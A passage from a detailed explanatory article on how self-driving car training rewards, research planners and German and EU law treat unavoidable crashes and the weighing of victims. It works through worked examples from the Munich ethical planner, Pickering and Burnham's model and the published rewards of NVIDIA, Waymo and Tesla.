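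A penalty that ignores speed has an odd effect when a crash is unavoidable. Alpamayo's training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same scene several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average:

A = r − (average r)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely. If every attempt ends in a collision, they all lose the same 10 points, so the penalty cancels out. Suppose one attempt brakes hard and earns 0.2 for progress, while another barely brakes and earns 0.5. Their rewards are −9.8 and −9.5, and the average is −9.65. Ignoring the small distance term, training makes the attempt that barely braked more likely. Under the Tartu reward, hard braking would score higher if it reduced the impact speed enough to outweigh the lost progress.

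This calculation assumes that the simulator records a collision as a yes or no, which NVIDIA doesn't specify in its post. Alpamayo should still brake when it can't avoid hitting pedestrians, because it learns the habit from training scenes, where braking prevents a collision far more often than it fails to. But if a company's reward leaves out impact speed, the training does little to teach the car to soften a crash that it can't avoid.

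NVIDIA's tests reported in *Alpamayo-R1* could not show how hard the car would have hit anyone, because the simulation stopped at the first close encounter with another road user.

| Reward | Depends on impact speed | Depends on who is hit | Depends on how many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sisask and colleagues | Yes, on the car's own speed | No | No |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | No | No | Only if the collisions happen one after another |
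| *Alpamayo-R1* | No | No | No |
| NVIDIA's AlpaGym example | No | No | Not specified |

None of these rewards estimates injuries, as some research planners do.

The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters, about three times as many as its predecessors, and was also trained with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using it as an offline teacher for smaller models that can run in a car. The announcement doesn't include the model's reward function. A carmaker can also retrain the model with its own data and rewards, so anyone assessing a particular car needs the carmaker's version as well as NVIDIA's.

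### Waymo's teachers, simulator and critic

Waymo trains large "teacher" models to drive, simulate traffic and judge how well the car drives. The teachers are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their output. If a teacher tended to protect some people over others, its student could learn to do the same.

In what it calls the inner loop, Waymo trains the driving model in simulation, including on potential collisions, by rewarding or penalising its actions. In the outer loop, a judging model called the Critic flags poor driving on real trips, and Waymo generates a better alternative to use as training data. The company then tests the retrained driver in simulation before releasing it. Waymo said in August 2026 that the Critic assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortably it brakes. It also said that vision-language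 models are too slow for real-time control, so the faster part of the system presumably handles an emergency.

In the 2025 slides *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, Waymo engineer Vanhoucke describes the basic method as copying what the expert did, and warns that a "mis-specified objective" can create safety hazards. Vanhoucke proposes having people rank the model's outputs, then training the model on their preferences. In the slides' example, a simulated road user gets too close to a pedestrian before this training and yields to one afterwards. The example comes from Waymo's traffic simulation, so it doesn't show that the company trains its cars this way.

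Waymo has not published the terms of its reward, their weights or the Critic's criteria for grading a collision. It is also unclear what Waymo uses as the better alternative in the outer loop when the Critic flags a crash in which every option would have hit somebody. A person or a model has to pick one, and the driver then learns from it, so a preference about victims could enter the system without anybody writing it into a cost function.

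### Motional and Tesla

Motional has moved from hand-written rules towards learned planning. One reason, given in Hu's *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning* (2025), is that rules conflict in unforeseen ways as they multiply, which makes them hard to debug. In the new planner, a neural network proposes a limited set of trajectories and an optimisation program adds more. A second network ranks them all for safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving. Reinforcement learning adds rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules.

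Hu gives no formula or weights. He also doesn't mention nuTonomy's ranked rulebooks, which put human safety above everything else. If Motional now adds safety and comfort together in one score, a large enough gain in comfort could outweigh a small risk to a pedestrian, which a strict ranking would never allow. An assessor would need the weights to tell whether this could happen.

Tesla has published less about its training objective than Motional has, though it has talked more about values. In June 2026 Tesla described version 14.2 of its Full Self-Driving software as "end-to-end driving models". Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI software, explained the approach in an October 2025 post, translated in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). One network takes in camera images, sound, maps and the car's motion, and outputs steering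 and acceleration. Elluswamy argues that human values are very hard to write as code and much easier to learn from data. "Self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems," he wrote, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. His example is a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane.

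His argument works well for puddles, because cameras have recorded many drivers steering around them, but less well for unavoidable crashes. Drivers in those crashes have a fraction of a second to act, so their actions may be weak evidence of what they value.

Tesla has far more data than NVIDIA used for Alpamayo. Elluswamy says that its fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. At 40 km/h, that is about 175 million km a day, and American drivers would cause roughly one death over that distance. So the fleet probably records fatal crashes. Tesla filters this data heavily, and it has not published whether the filtered data still includes crashes or which drivers' reactions it treats as good examples. Elluswamy also said that Tesla's simulator can be used for reinforcement learning, but he did not say whether the company had trained its released software that way. Tesla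 has not published its imitation objective or any reward function it may use.

### How a preference about victims could arise unprogrammed

In the earlier example, braking has a 0.3 chance of hitting a group of five, and swerving has a 0.6 chance of hitting one person. If the car would hit the five one after another, each collision carries a penalty of 0.75, and the drive continues after a collision, the expected penalty is 1.125 for braking and 0.45 for swerving, so training favours swerving. If the drive ends at the first collision, the expected penalties are 0.225 and 0.45, so training favours braking. Whether the car learns to act as if it were counting victims could therefore depend on a setting that somebody chose for convenience. Published rewards do add up penalties, which might lead a trained driver to spare the larger group, but only if such choices came up often in training.

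Uneven training data has a better documented effect, although it affects detection rather than the choice of manoeuvre. The philosopher Peter Singer told Berk that biased data and the way cameras work make some AI systems less reliable at detecting dark-skinned pedestrians. If a car travelling at 50 km/h has just enough room to stop for a pedestrian, detecting her 0.2 seconds later means hitting her at about 24 km/h. Over many crashes, a fleet with this fault would injure dark-skinned pedestrians more often, even though its planner gave everybody equal weight. Singer's remark doesn't show that any deployed car has the fault.

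Imitation could also pass on human reflexes. A driver who swerves into the oncoming lane without looking leaves much the same recording as one who first checked that it was empty. A network trained on enough of these recordings might swerve away from whatever is directly ahead, even when someone is alongside. An observer would think the network valued the people in front more highly. This too is only a possibility, and NVIDIA's removal of unsafe clips makes it less likely. Reinforcement learning could also correct it if the simulation often includes someone in the lane alongside.

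A model could also learn to prefer crashes with fewer victims from the people who grade its driving, at Waymo as well as at Aurora. At Waymo, this could happen if the raters described in Vanhoucke's slides regularly preferred the crash with fewer victims when comparing two. Waymo has not said whether the raters see such cases.

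## Planners built to minimise expected harm

Unlike the published training rewards, a few research planners estimate injuries, and one multiplies its estimate by the number of people the car would hit. The best documented planner comes from the Technical University of Munich. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) gives its formulas, and the code is public, so anyone can check how the planner weighs one road user's risk against another's.

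### How the Munich planner estimates harm

Like Apollo, the Munich planner drafts a set of trajectories and scores each one. For every road user nearby, it calculates a risk

R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm if the collision happens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

To find p, a neural network predicts each road user's position at intervals of a tenth of a second. Each prediction is a most likely position with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The planner works out how much of that probability lies inside the space the car would occupy at the same moment. If there is a 3% chance that a cyclist will be in that space, p is 0.03.

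H depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's speed. If A and B have masses m and speeds v, and their directions of travel differ by an angle α, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other. In a head-on crash that is the sum of their speeds, and in a rear-end crash it is the difference. The fraction in front divides this speed between them, with the larger share going to the lighter one. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s:

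- pedestrian: 1,500/1,575 × 10 = 9.5 m/s
- car: 75/1,575 × 10 = 0.5 m/s

The planner then converts the change of speed into harm with an S-shaped curve:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. In the raw data, a hit on the driver's side looked worse than the same hit on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The team removed this difference by making the two sides symmetrical. This is fairer to front-seat passengers, but it discards information about how many people a crash would hurt.

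H is the probability of an injury of grade 3 ("serious") or higher on a standard medical scale. A 40% chance of a badly broken leg therefore counts the same as a 40% chance of death. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this measure because they did not want to settle whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also left out age, gender and every other personal characteristic.

A trajectory may come close to the same cyclist at several moments. The planner uses only the highest value of p × H along the trajectory, because those near-collisions are not independent.

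### Four principles in one cost function

Before it compares trajectories, the planner sets aside any whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level. Normally it then weighs risk against comfort and progress. If no trajectory meets the limit, it ignores comfort and progress and compares the trajectories on risk alone. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral thesis, gives the cost of risk for n road users as

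J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B/n)·Σ rᵢRᵢ

The weights w set the importance of each part:

- J_B, the "Bayes" principle, is the average of everyone's risk.
- J_E, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- J_M, the maximin principle, is the worst harm H that the trajectory could do to anyone, however unlikely, adjusted to a comparable scale.
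- The last part is the responsibility principle. It discounts the risk of a road user who helped to create the danger, by a factor r that is always less than 1.

A pedestrian who steps out against the rules and has an r of 0.5 counts half as much in the average as one with an r of 0. Keeping r below 1 ensures that the planner never favours a manoeuvre because it endangers her. But the team has not fixed the values of r, and the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

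Geisslinger's thesis shows why he doesn't rely on a single principle. A planner using only the equality principle would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one, because the first option treats both people alike. With only the maximin principle, it would choose certain harm of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to another over a 50% chance of harm of 1 to each.

Averaging seems to take the number of people out of the calculation, but it doesn't. In any one scene, n is the same for every trajectory, so the average puts them in the same order as the sum would. Take again the car that can brake, with a 0.3 chance of hitting a group, or swerve, with a 0.6 chance of hitting one person. Suppose H is 0.5 in every collision, and leave out the car's own passengers. For a group of five, with equal weights on the first three principles:

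| | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Worst harm | Same | Same |
| Sum of the two rows that differ | 0.175 | 0.15 |

The car swerves. With four people in the group, the two manoeuvres tie. With three, the car brakes, although simply adding up the risks would favour swerving, because the equality principle counts against putting all the risk on one person.

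The same principle has the strange side effect that people who are in no danger can change the car's choice. Suppose there are three people in the group, and two more are standing on the far pavement, where neither manoeuvre endangers them. The planner includes those two in its averages as road users with zero risk. The totals become 0.165 for braking and 0.15 for swerving, so the car now swerves.

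The Munich planner therefore does give weight to numbers, but to numbers of road users, so a full bus still counts once.

To choose the weights, he ran an online survey in which volunteers answered nine questions, each offering two ways of dividing risk between two people. He kept 247 of the 273 sets of answers. On average, they gave a weight of 53.5% to the Bayes principle, 34.7% to maximin and 11.7% to equality. With these weights, the car in the example swerves for any group of three or more, as it would if it simply minimised the sum of the risks. The respondents were mostly young men, and mostly from Germany, so the weights are weak evidence of a social consensus.

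### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested several versions of the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes. The baseline version had no risk terms at all, and the selfish version minimised only the risk to its own car. This table adds up the harm from every simulated crash:

| Version | Own car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
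|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Pedestrians and cyclists are also included among "all other road users", and the total is the sum of the first two columns.

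Most of the benefit came from estimating risk at all, since even the selfish version nearly halved the total harm. The combined version barely improved on that total, but it cut the harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half while slightly increasing the harm to the car's own occupants. The version that only minimised average risk, the closest to casualty minimisation, had the lowest total. Maximin alone did almost as badly as the baseline, presumably because it leaves out how likely a collision is.

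These differences are based on few crashes. H is a probability of serious injury, so 3.41 and 1.50 are roughly the numbers of serious injuries expected in 2,000 scenarios. In the 2022 tests, which used equal weights, crashes did about the same harm to other road users under the ethical version as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

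The scenarios also differ from ordinary traffic. Some were designed to be nearly unsolvable, and the winning planners in a 2023 competition on CommonRoad scenarios solved only 36% to 50% of the ones they were given. The other road users follow fixed paths and don't react to the car, so Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle.

He also tried different limits on acceptable risk, using the baseline planner. Without a limit, the average risk was 10.8 in 100,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 reduced it to 7.1, but a stricter limit of 1 in a million reduced it only to 8.6. This is probably because hardly any trajectory in a dangerous scene meets such a strict limit, and when none does, the limit no longer rules anything out.

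Geisslinger found that the ethical and selfish versions usually drove almost identically, and that the differences showed up only over many scenarios. An assessor watching one of these cars would therefore struggle to identify its principles. In a few scenes, however, the best trajectories under two principles were more than 10 m apart after two seconds, so such scenes would be useful for testing which principle a car follows.

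### A planner that multiplies by the number of people

The planner that comes closest to the popular picture is a simpler one. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, consider a car that must either hit a rigid barrier ahead or steer into a group of pedestrians. Both collisions are certain, so the formula has no probability in it:

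cost = severity × number of people

Pickering and Burnham base severity for pedestrians on impact speed, drawing on studies of real crashes, including 108 British collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. For people in the car, they base it on how far the front of the car crumples, which they calculate by modelling a Toyota Yaris as a mass on a spring. They place both measurements on a five-step scale with scores of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400, and interpolate between the steps. The scores are the squares of 1!, 2!, 3!, 4! and 5!. Pickering and Burnham chose them to rise steeply, so that the car would strongly prioritise avoiding the worst crashes, and did not derive them from injury data.

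Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s, 10 m from both the barrier and the pedestrians, and brakes at 5 m/s². It will hit either one at 17.3 m/s, which gives a score of 238 for each pedestrian. An empty car always hits the barrier, because nobody inside can be hurt. With people inside, the published results don't match the published formula. For a car with two occupants, Pickering and Burnham calculate that the front crumples by 0.687 m, which should put a weight of 0.71 on the step scoring 576 and 0.29 on the step scoring 36, giving 417 for each occupant. Their published total of 390 for both occupants results only if the weights are swapped, and their figure for a single occupant has the same error.

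| People in the car | Barrier cost, published | Barrier cost, recalculated | Steers into pedestrians, published | Steers into pedestrians, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 264 | 348 | If there is only one | If there is only one |
| Two | 390 | 834 | If there is only one | If there are three or fewer |

The formula assigns a score of 715 to hitting three pedestrians, so under the formula, a car with two people in it should hit them rather than the barrier.

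This result comes more from the scale than from utilitarian ethics. The scale gives 36 points to a pedestrian hit at about 56 km/h, and about the same to an occupant whose car has used up its crumple zone. Yet Pickering and Burnham describe crumpling up to that point as low-risk, while in their British data every pedestrian hit at between 50 and 60 km/h was severely or fatally injured. A planner that counts people correctly can still choose badly if its scale gives such different injuries similar scores.

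### Expected harm as a training cost

A car can also learn to limit expected harm without calculating it on the road. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a neural network in simulation on 1,300 scenes recorded by Waymo cars. They took the harm formula and the first three principles from the Munich planner, and used them as a training cost with an upper limit. In simplified form, training maximises

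reward − λ × (risk cost − limit)

The multiplier λ grows while the risk cost is above the limit, so the penalty for exceeding the limit keeps rising. The ordinary reward also weights collisions by severity, with −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Training replays dangerous moments more often than uneventful ones because they are rare.

In 75 new scenes, a driver trained without any risk term put other road users at an average risk of 0.398. With the strictest limit, that fell to 0.071 for a version that considered everyone's risk and to 0.099 for one that considered only its own. The gap between these two versions is small compared with the variation between scenes, which had a standard deviation of about 0.07 for both. With one of the simpler networks in the same study, the version that considered only its own risk was safer for others. As in Munich, including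 any estimate of risk made far more difference than whose risk was included.

This network could not have counted a large group, because it receives data on only the eight nearest vehicles and at most four pedestrians or cyclists. A fifth pedestrian would not change its input. A designer who wanted it to count casualties would have to change its inputs as well as its cost function.

*How to Brake?* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to emergency braking in a line of three moving vehicles. It estimates harm from the relative speed at impact, and also calculates each vehicle's speed just after a collision. That second speed matters for the middle vehicle, which can be hit from behind and also hit the vehicle in front. The Munich formula, by contrast, treats each collision separately.

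### Whose risk the car considers

The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* can minimise the risk to its own car (the egoistic setting), the risk to everyone else (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). It also accounts for the different things two road users may know about each other. For example, a driver who has the car in her blind spot can't tell what it will do next, so the planner assigns her a higher risk than its own car.

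Over 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging and motorway traffic, switching from the egoistic to the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7% to 9% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22%, depending on how well they could predict the car. The altruistic setting gave the worst overall result because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others safer than the collective setting did. Even when it took the risk to others into account, the car accelerated into a narrow gap if they could predict its movements well, and otherwise stayed out of it.

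The study criticises the Munich planner for ignoring such differences between road users. The criticism is fair about uncertainty but not about severity, because in the example of the car and the pedestrian, the Munich formula gives the pedestrian a change of speed 20 times the car's. The study's own measure of severity is cruder, since it uses kinetic energy and does not estimate injury.

| Planner | Measure of harm | How it combines road users | Counts people inside a vehicle |
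|---|---|---|---|
| Geisslinger and colleagues | Chance of serious injury | Average, adjusted for equality, worst harm and responsibility | No |
| Pickering and Burnham | Five-step scale based on impact speed or crumpling | Multiplies by the number of people | Yes, in its own car |
| Li and Okhrin | Chance of serious injury | Average, adjusted for equality and worst harm, in training only | No |
| *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* | Kinetic energy | Average | No |

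Only Pickering and Burnham's planner counts people directly. The others average the risk across road users, so five pedestrians the car detects separately carry more weight than one, but five people in a minibus do not.

### Whether the estimates are good enough to act on

Critics doubt that a car can estimate injuries accurately enough to choose a manoeuvre. But a planner can tolerate some error, because it only has to rank its options correctly. If it overestimates every injury by half, its choice stays the same. It also doesn't need precise figures to choose hitting a parked car at 20 km/h over hitting a cyclist at 50 km/h.

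Errors that affect one option more than another are a bigger problem, and the Munich planner has several. Its collision probability covers uncertainty about how others will move, but not errors by the car's own sensors or controls. The movement predictions are also doubtful. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* used the same prediction network and found that it often produced physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments of a prediction, which matter most in an emergency. The paper had to substitute a simpler model in those cases.

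Another flaw is that the injury curve never quite reaches zero, so it assigns some harm even to a collision that changes nobody's speed. Geisslinger considers this unimportant, because two road users who don't change speed haven't collided. But a car that hits a pedestrian hardly changes speed, as the figure of 0.5 m/s shows, so the planner slightly overestimates the harm on the car's side whenever it evaluates such a collision.

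There are objections to the ethics as well as the numbers. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo replied to the Munich paper in 2023 that it took some of its principles out of context, and that these may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The principles conflict in the example with the group of three, where the Bayes principle favours swerving and the equality principle favours braking. Geisslinger would probably answer that this is why the principles have weights. But the weights then determine the decision, and he derived them from questions about only two people at a time.

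A related worry is that a small error, such as misjudging the road's grip, could reverse a choice between lives. In Pickering and Burnham's example, if the car braked at 8 m/s² instead of 5, it would hit at 15.5 m/s instead of 17.3. Because the scale is so steep, the cost per pedestrian would drop about sevenfold, from 238 to about 35.

When two options carry nearly equal expected harm, the choice between them barely changes the total but can affect who is hurt. The car also recalculates many times a second, so a near tie could make it begin a swerve and then abandon it, which may be worse than either option. An engineer could prevent this by requiring a swerve to beat braking by a clear margin. The Google patent on moving for a better view contains a threshold of this kind. A margin makes the car steadier and easier to predict, but it means accepting slightly more expected harm.

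### The helmeted motorcyclist

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet would probably suffer less, so a car that minimises expected harm hits her, which penalises her for being careful. If riders knew this, some might decide that wearing a helmet made them more likely to be hit.

The Munich planner avoids the problem by leaving helmets out of its harm formula. The formula uses mass, speed, angle, area of impact and whether the road user has a vehicle around them, so both riders get the same H. As a result, the car doesn't minimise harm as far as it could, because its cameras might well detect a helmet. The planner could instead apply the responsibility principle. If H were 0.6 for the rider without a helmet and 0.4 for the other, an r of one third for riding without a helmet would reduce the first rider's risk by a third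 and make the two risks equal. But the car would then be deciding how much protection a person loses for breaking a helmet law, which is close to punishing them.

Leaving out helmets does not remove the objection entirely, because mass has a similar effect. Suppose the car weighs 1,500 kg and must hit one of two stationary vehicles at 10 m/s:

| Vehicle hit | Change of speed for that vehicle | Change of speed for the car |
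|---|---|---|
| 2,500 kg SUV | 3.8 m/s | 6.3 m/s |
| 1,000 kg small car | 6.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |

A planner that minimised harm only to people outside its own car would hit the SUV, leaving the SUV's owner worse off for having bought a heavy vehicle, while one that protected only its own occupants would hit the small car. The two vehicles' changes of speed always add up to 10 m/s, so the choice of target matters much less if the planner gives both sides equal weight. The objection is therefore strongest against planners that count only harm to the people they might hit.

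Steering towards better protected people isn't always wrong. Many people would want a car to hit another car at low speed rather than a cyclist, because the people in the other car have more protection. The helmet case seems worse because the rider chose to protect herself and the two riders are otherwise alike. A designer can accept the first kind of difference and exclude the second, as Geisslinger and colleagues did, but that requires a decision about fairness as well as the aim of minimising harm.

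### Computing time

The short time available for calculation in an emergency is now a much weaker objection to these planners, even though they may have to check hundreds of trajectories against everyone nearby. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) sets out the method of calculating risk that the planner with egoistic, altruistic and collective settings uses. Calculating this risk directly requires a four-dimensional integral. When the uncertainties are bell-shaped and the severity formula is based on kinetic energy, the method reduces the integral to two dimensions, which makes it fast enough for planning in real time.

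Other researchers simplify the calculations to save time. Li and Okhrin first check whether the average predicted paths overlap, and calculate a collision probability only if they do. This gives a probability of zero to a pedestrian whom the car would narrowly miss on the average paths but might easily hit. Pickering and Burnham use a spring model in place of a detailed crash simulation, which would be far too slow to run in a car. In a test at 56 km/h, the detailed simulation gave 0.563 m of crumpling and the spring model 0.584 m, a difference of 4%. That error is small compared with the arbitrary steps of the severity scale. In harm minimisation, obtaining good inputs and deciding what to value are harder than finishing the calculations in time.

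### Whether any deployed car does this

No company has said publicly that its deployed cars run a planner of this kind, and the results for all the planners described here come from simulation.

Chalmers' *VITA*, a Swedish research project planned for 2027 and 2028, aims to build a planner that minimises injuries when a collision is unavoidable. According to the project's description, current planning frameworks "optimize for collision avoidance alone" and cannot distinguish between the consequences of different collisions. Chalmers has an interest in stressing the gap the project is meant to fill, and the description names no particular cars. The claim is too strong for research planners, because the Munich planner does distinguish between consequences. It is closer to industry practice and fits Apollo's published code and the published training rewards fairly well, though some of those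 rewards include simple severity weights.

An assessor who can search a car's software should find a planner like the one in Munich easy to recognise. It needs two things that a planner designed only to avoid collisions does not: an estimated mass for every road user, and coefficients that convert a change of speed into a probability of injury.

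## What laws and ethical codes require

No law in Germany, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China or the United States requires a car to minimise casualties. German and EU law forbid some of the weightings that an exact calculation would need, and nearly all the texts leave open whether a car may count people.

### Germany's ethics commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the country's constitutional court, chaired it, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its 20 rules are guidance, not law. Three of them deal with unavoidable crashes:

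- Rule 7 tells designers to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 holds that nobody can standardise a choice between one human life and another, because it depends on the actual situation.
- Rule 9 bans any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and bans offsetting victims against one another. It adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

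Rule 9 looks contradictory, since a car programmed to reduce the number of injuries would presumably hit one person rather than five. The Commission argues that nobody knows who will be standing where when engineers write the software, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

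In 2006, in a case about shooting down hijacked aircraft, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. An interview in the Technical University of Munich's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* distinguishes such an emergency, where the people on board are identifiable, from general programming, which doesn't classify the victims in advance.

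The argument works well if people are equally likely to end up in any position. Suppose six people draw lots for their places, five in the car's path and one beside it, and the car kills whoever it hits. Each person has a five in six chance of dying if the car always brakes, but a one in six chance if it always steers towards the smaller group, so before the draw all six would choose the rule that it steers.

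The Commission's condition is that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Road users aren't randomly assigned to be pedestrians or cyclists, so a planner that reduces total casualties can still increase the risk to some people. If 100 emergencies a year each involved five pedestrians ahead of a car and one cyclist alongside, with too little time to stop, cars that only braked would hit 500 pedestrians. Cars that swerved to hit fewer people would hit 100 cyclists instead. The total would fall by 80%, but a person who always cycles alone would be worse off. Read strictly, the condition rules out a planner that swerves in this way. It would more easily allow one that slows down earlier for everybody.

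The Commission regards killing or seriously injuring a person as wrong without exception, even in an emergency. If several people are already in imminent danger, it finds it reasonable to demand the action that kills the fewest, but its members couldn't agree on this and recommended further study. For example, a car might be unable to stop for six people in its lane, five on the left and one on the right. All six are already in danger, so counting casualties might be acceptable. If the sixth person is on the pavement instead, the Commission rejects swerving towards her, because only the swerve would endanger her.

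The Commission acknowledges that Rule 7 has a difficulty too, because damage to property can also harm people. A collision with a road tanker could spill oil, and cutting off a city's electricity could hurt many people. The Commission kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

### The Mercedes statement

In October 2016, soon after the Commission first met, the magazine *Car and Driver* published an interview with Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz. He said that if one person could be saved for certain, the car should save that person, and that this meant the person in the car. He reasoned that if a car sacrifices its occupants to spare somebody else, nobody can know what will happen to that other person afterwards.

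News outlets reported that Mercedes had decided to put its customers ahead of pedestrians. Daimler, then the parent company, replied that it had made no such decision. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that German law did not permit choosing one person over another.

Neither statement is evidence about software, because von Hugo was discussing cars that Mercedes had yet to build, and the correction describes a policy without saying how a planner would carry it out. His point about uncertainty has some merit, since a car has more information about its own occupants' protection than about anyone else's. But it can't support a general priority for occupants, because the harm to a pedestrian is fairly predictable when a car is heading straight for her at 50 km/h.

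The Commission holds that nobody may impose a duty on a car's user to die for others, but also that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. In its example, a driver on a hillside road meets children playing and could spare them by going over the cliff. The Commission doesn't say which way the car should steer, but it objects that if a programmer settles this beforehand, the decision no longer belongs to the person whose life is at stake.

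### German traffic law

In 2021 the German parliament added rules for driverless cars in approved operating areas to the road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Each car needs an accident-avoidance system that

- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests when it can't avoid harming one of them, with human life first;
- gives no further weight to personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering one human life or another.

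The act doesn't mention the number of people. A company could argue that the first requirement supports counting, because hitting one person rather than five reduces harm. But the government's explanation of the bill, which the Bundestag published in 2021, ties the rules to human dignity and the right to life, the principles behind the aircraft ruling. The explanation repeats the Commission's priority for human life and its ban on personal characteristics, but omits both the ban on offsetting victims and the sentence that might permit general programming. The government preferred a general rule because no list of dilemmas could be complete.

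In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022), Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (a former member of the Commission) find it plausible that the act follows the Commission and the court in refusing to offset one life against another. They still want a clear statement on this, and think it should come from the state because companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide.

The ban on using personal characteristics can change whom a casualty-minimising car hits. Suppose a car must hit either two people in their twenties, each with a 20% chance of serious injury, or one person of eighty with a 50% chance (the figures are invented). Hitting the two younger people gives fewer expected injuries, 0.4 against 0.5, but German law forbids the car to use their ages. If the planner instead applies an average risk of 30% to everybody, it expects 0.6 injuries from hitting the younger pair and 0.3 from hitting the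 older person, so the car hits the older person. An injury formula that uses an age estimate probably breaches the act, but the act doesn't clearly forbid a count based on average injury rates.

The act doesn't define personal characteristics. The government's examples are age, sex, and physical or mental constitution, so the Munich planner's use of mass and of whether someone is inside a vehicle would probably be allowed. It is more doubtful whether the planner may give less weight to the risk to people who helped to create the danger. Kriebitz and colleagues ask whether obeying the traffic rules counts as a personal characteristic, which the act leaves open.

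A separate approval regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament last amended in May 2026, sets out the technical details. It requires the car to detect people, animals and objects, predict their movements, weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected, and then brake or swerve accordingly. The prediction must assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s², the same kind of assumption that Mobileye's RSS uses to set a safe distance. The duty to weigh risks is the closest German law comes to requiring a calculation of harm, but the regulation prescribes no formula and does not require the car to add up harm across people.

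The regulation requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. It therefore does not require a car to swerve into one person to save five. If the car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it may not put its occupants' protection ahead of theirs. A planner built on von Hugo's original statement would break this rule.

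Shuttle buses raise a more ordinary conflict between the safety of occupants and that of others. If passengers may be standing or unbelted, the regulation limits acceleration to 2.4 m/s² in normal operation, but allows more when the danger to passengers and other people requires it. If the limit covers braking too, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14 m to stop within it, compared with about 4 m when braking at 8 m/s². Stopping for a child 8 m ahead would throw standing passengers forward, and the regulation does not specify how to weigh their injuries against the child's.

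### The EU and the United Nations

Regulation 2022/1426 sets the EU's technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. They include emergency braking or steering that avoids foreseeable collisions and minimises risks to occupants and other road users. Like German law, the regulation forbids weighting people by personal characteristics or prioritising occupants over people outside the car. The avoidance strategy should also take account of road users' vulnerability, which allows a weighting for severity of harm that protects cyclists more than people in cars. The regulation has no rule about the number of casualties.

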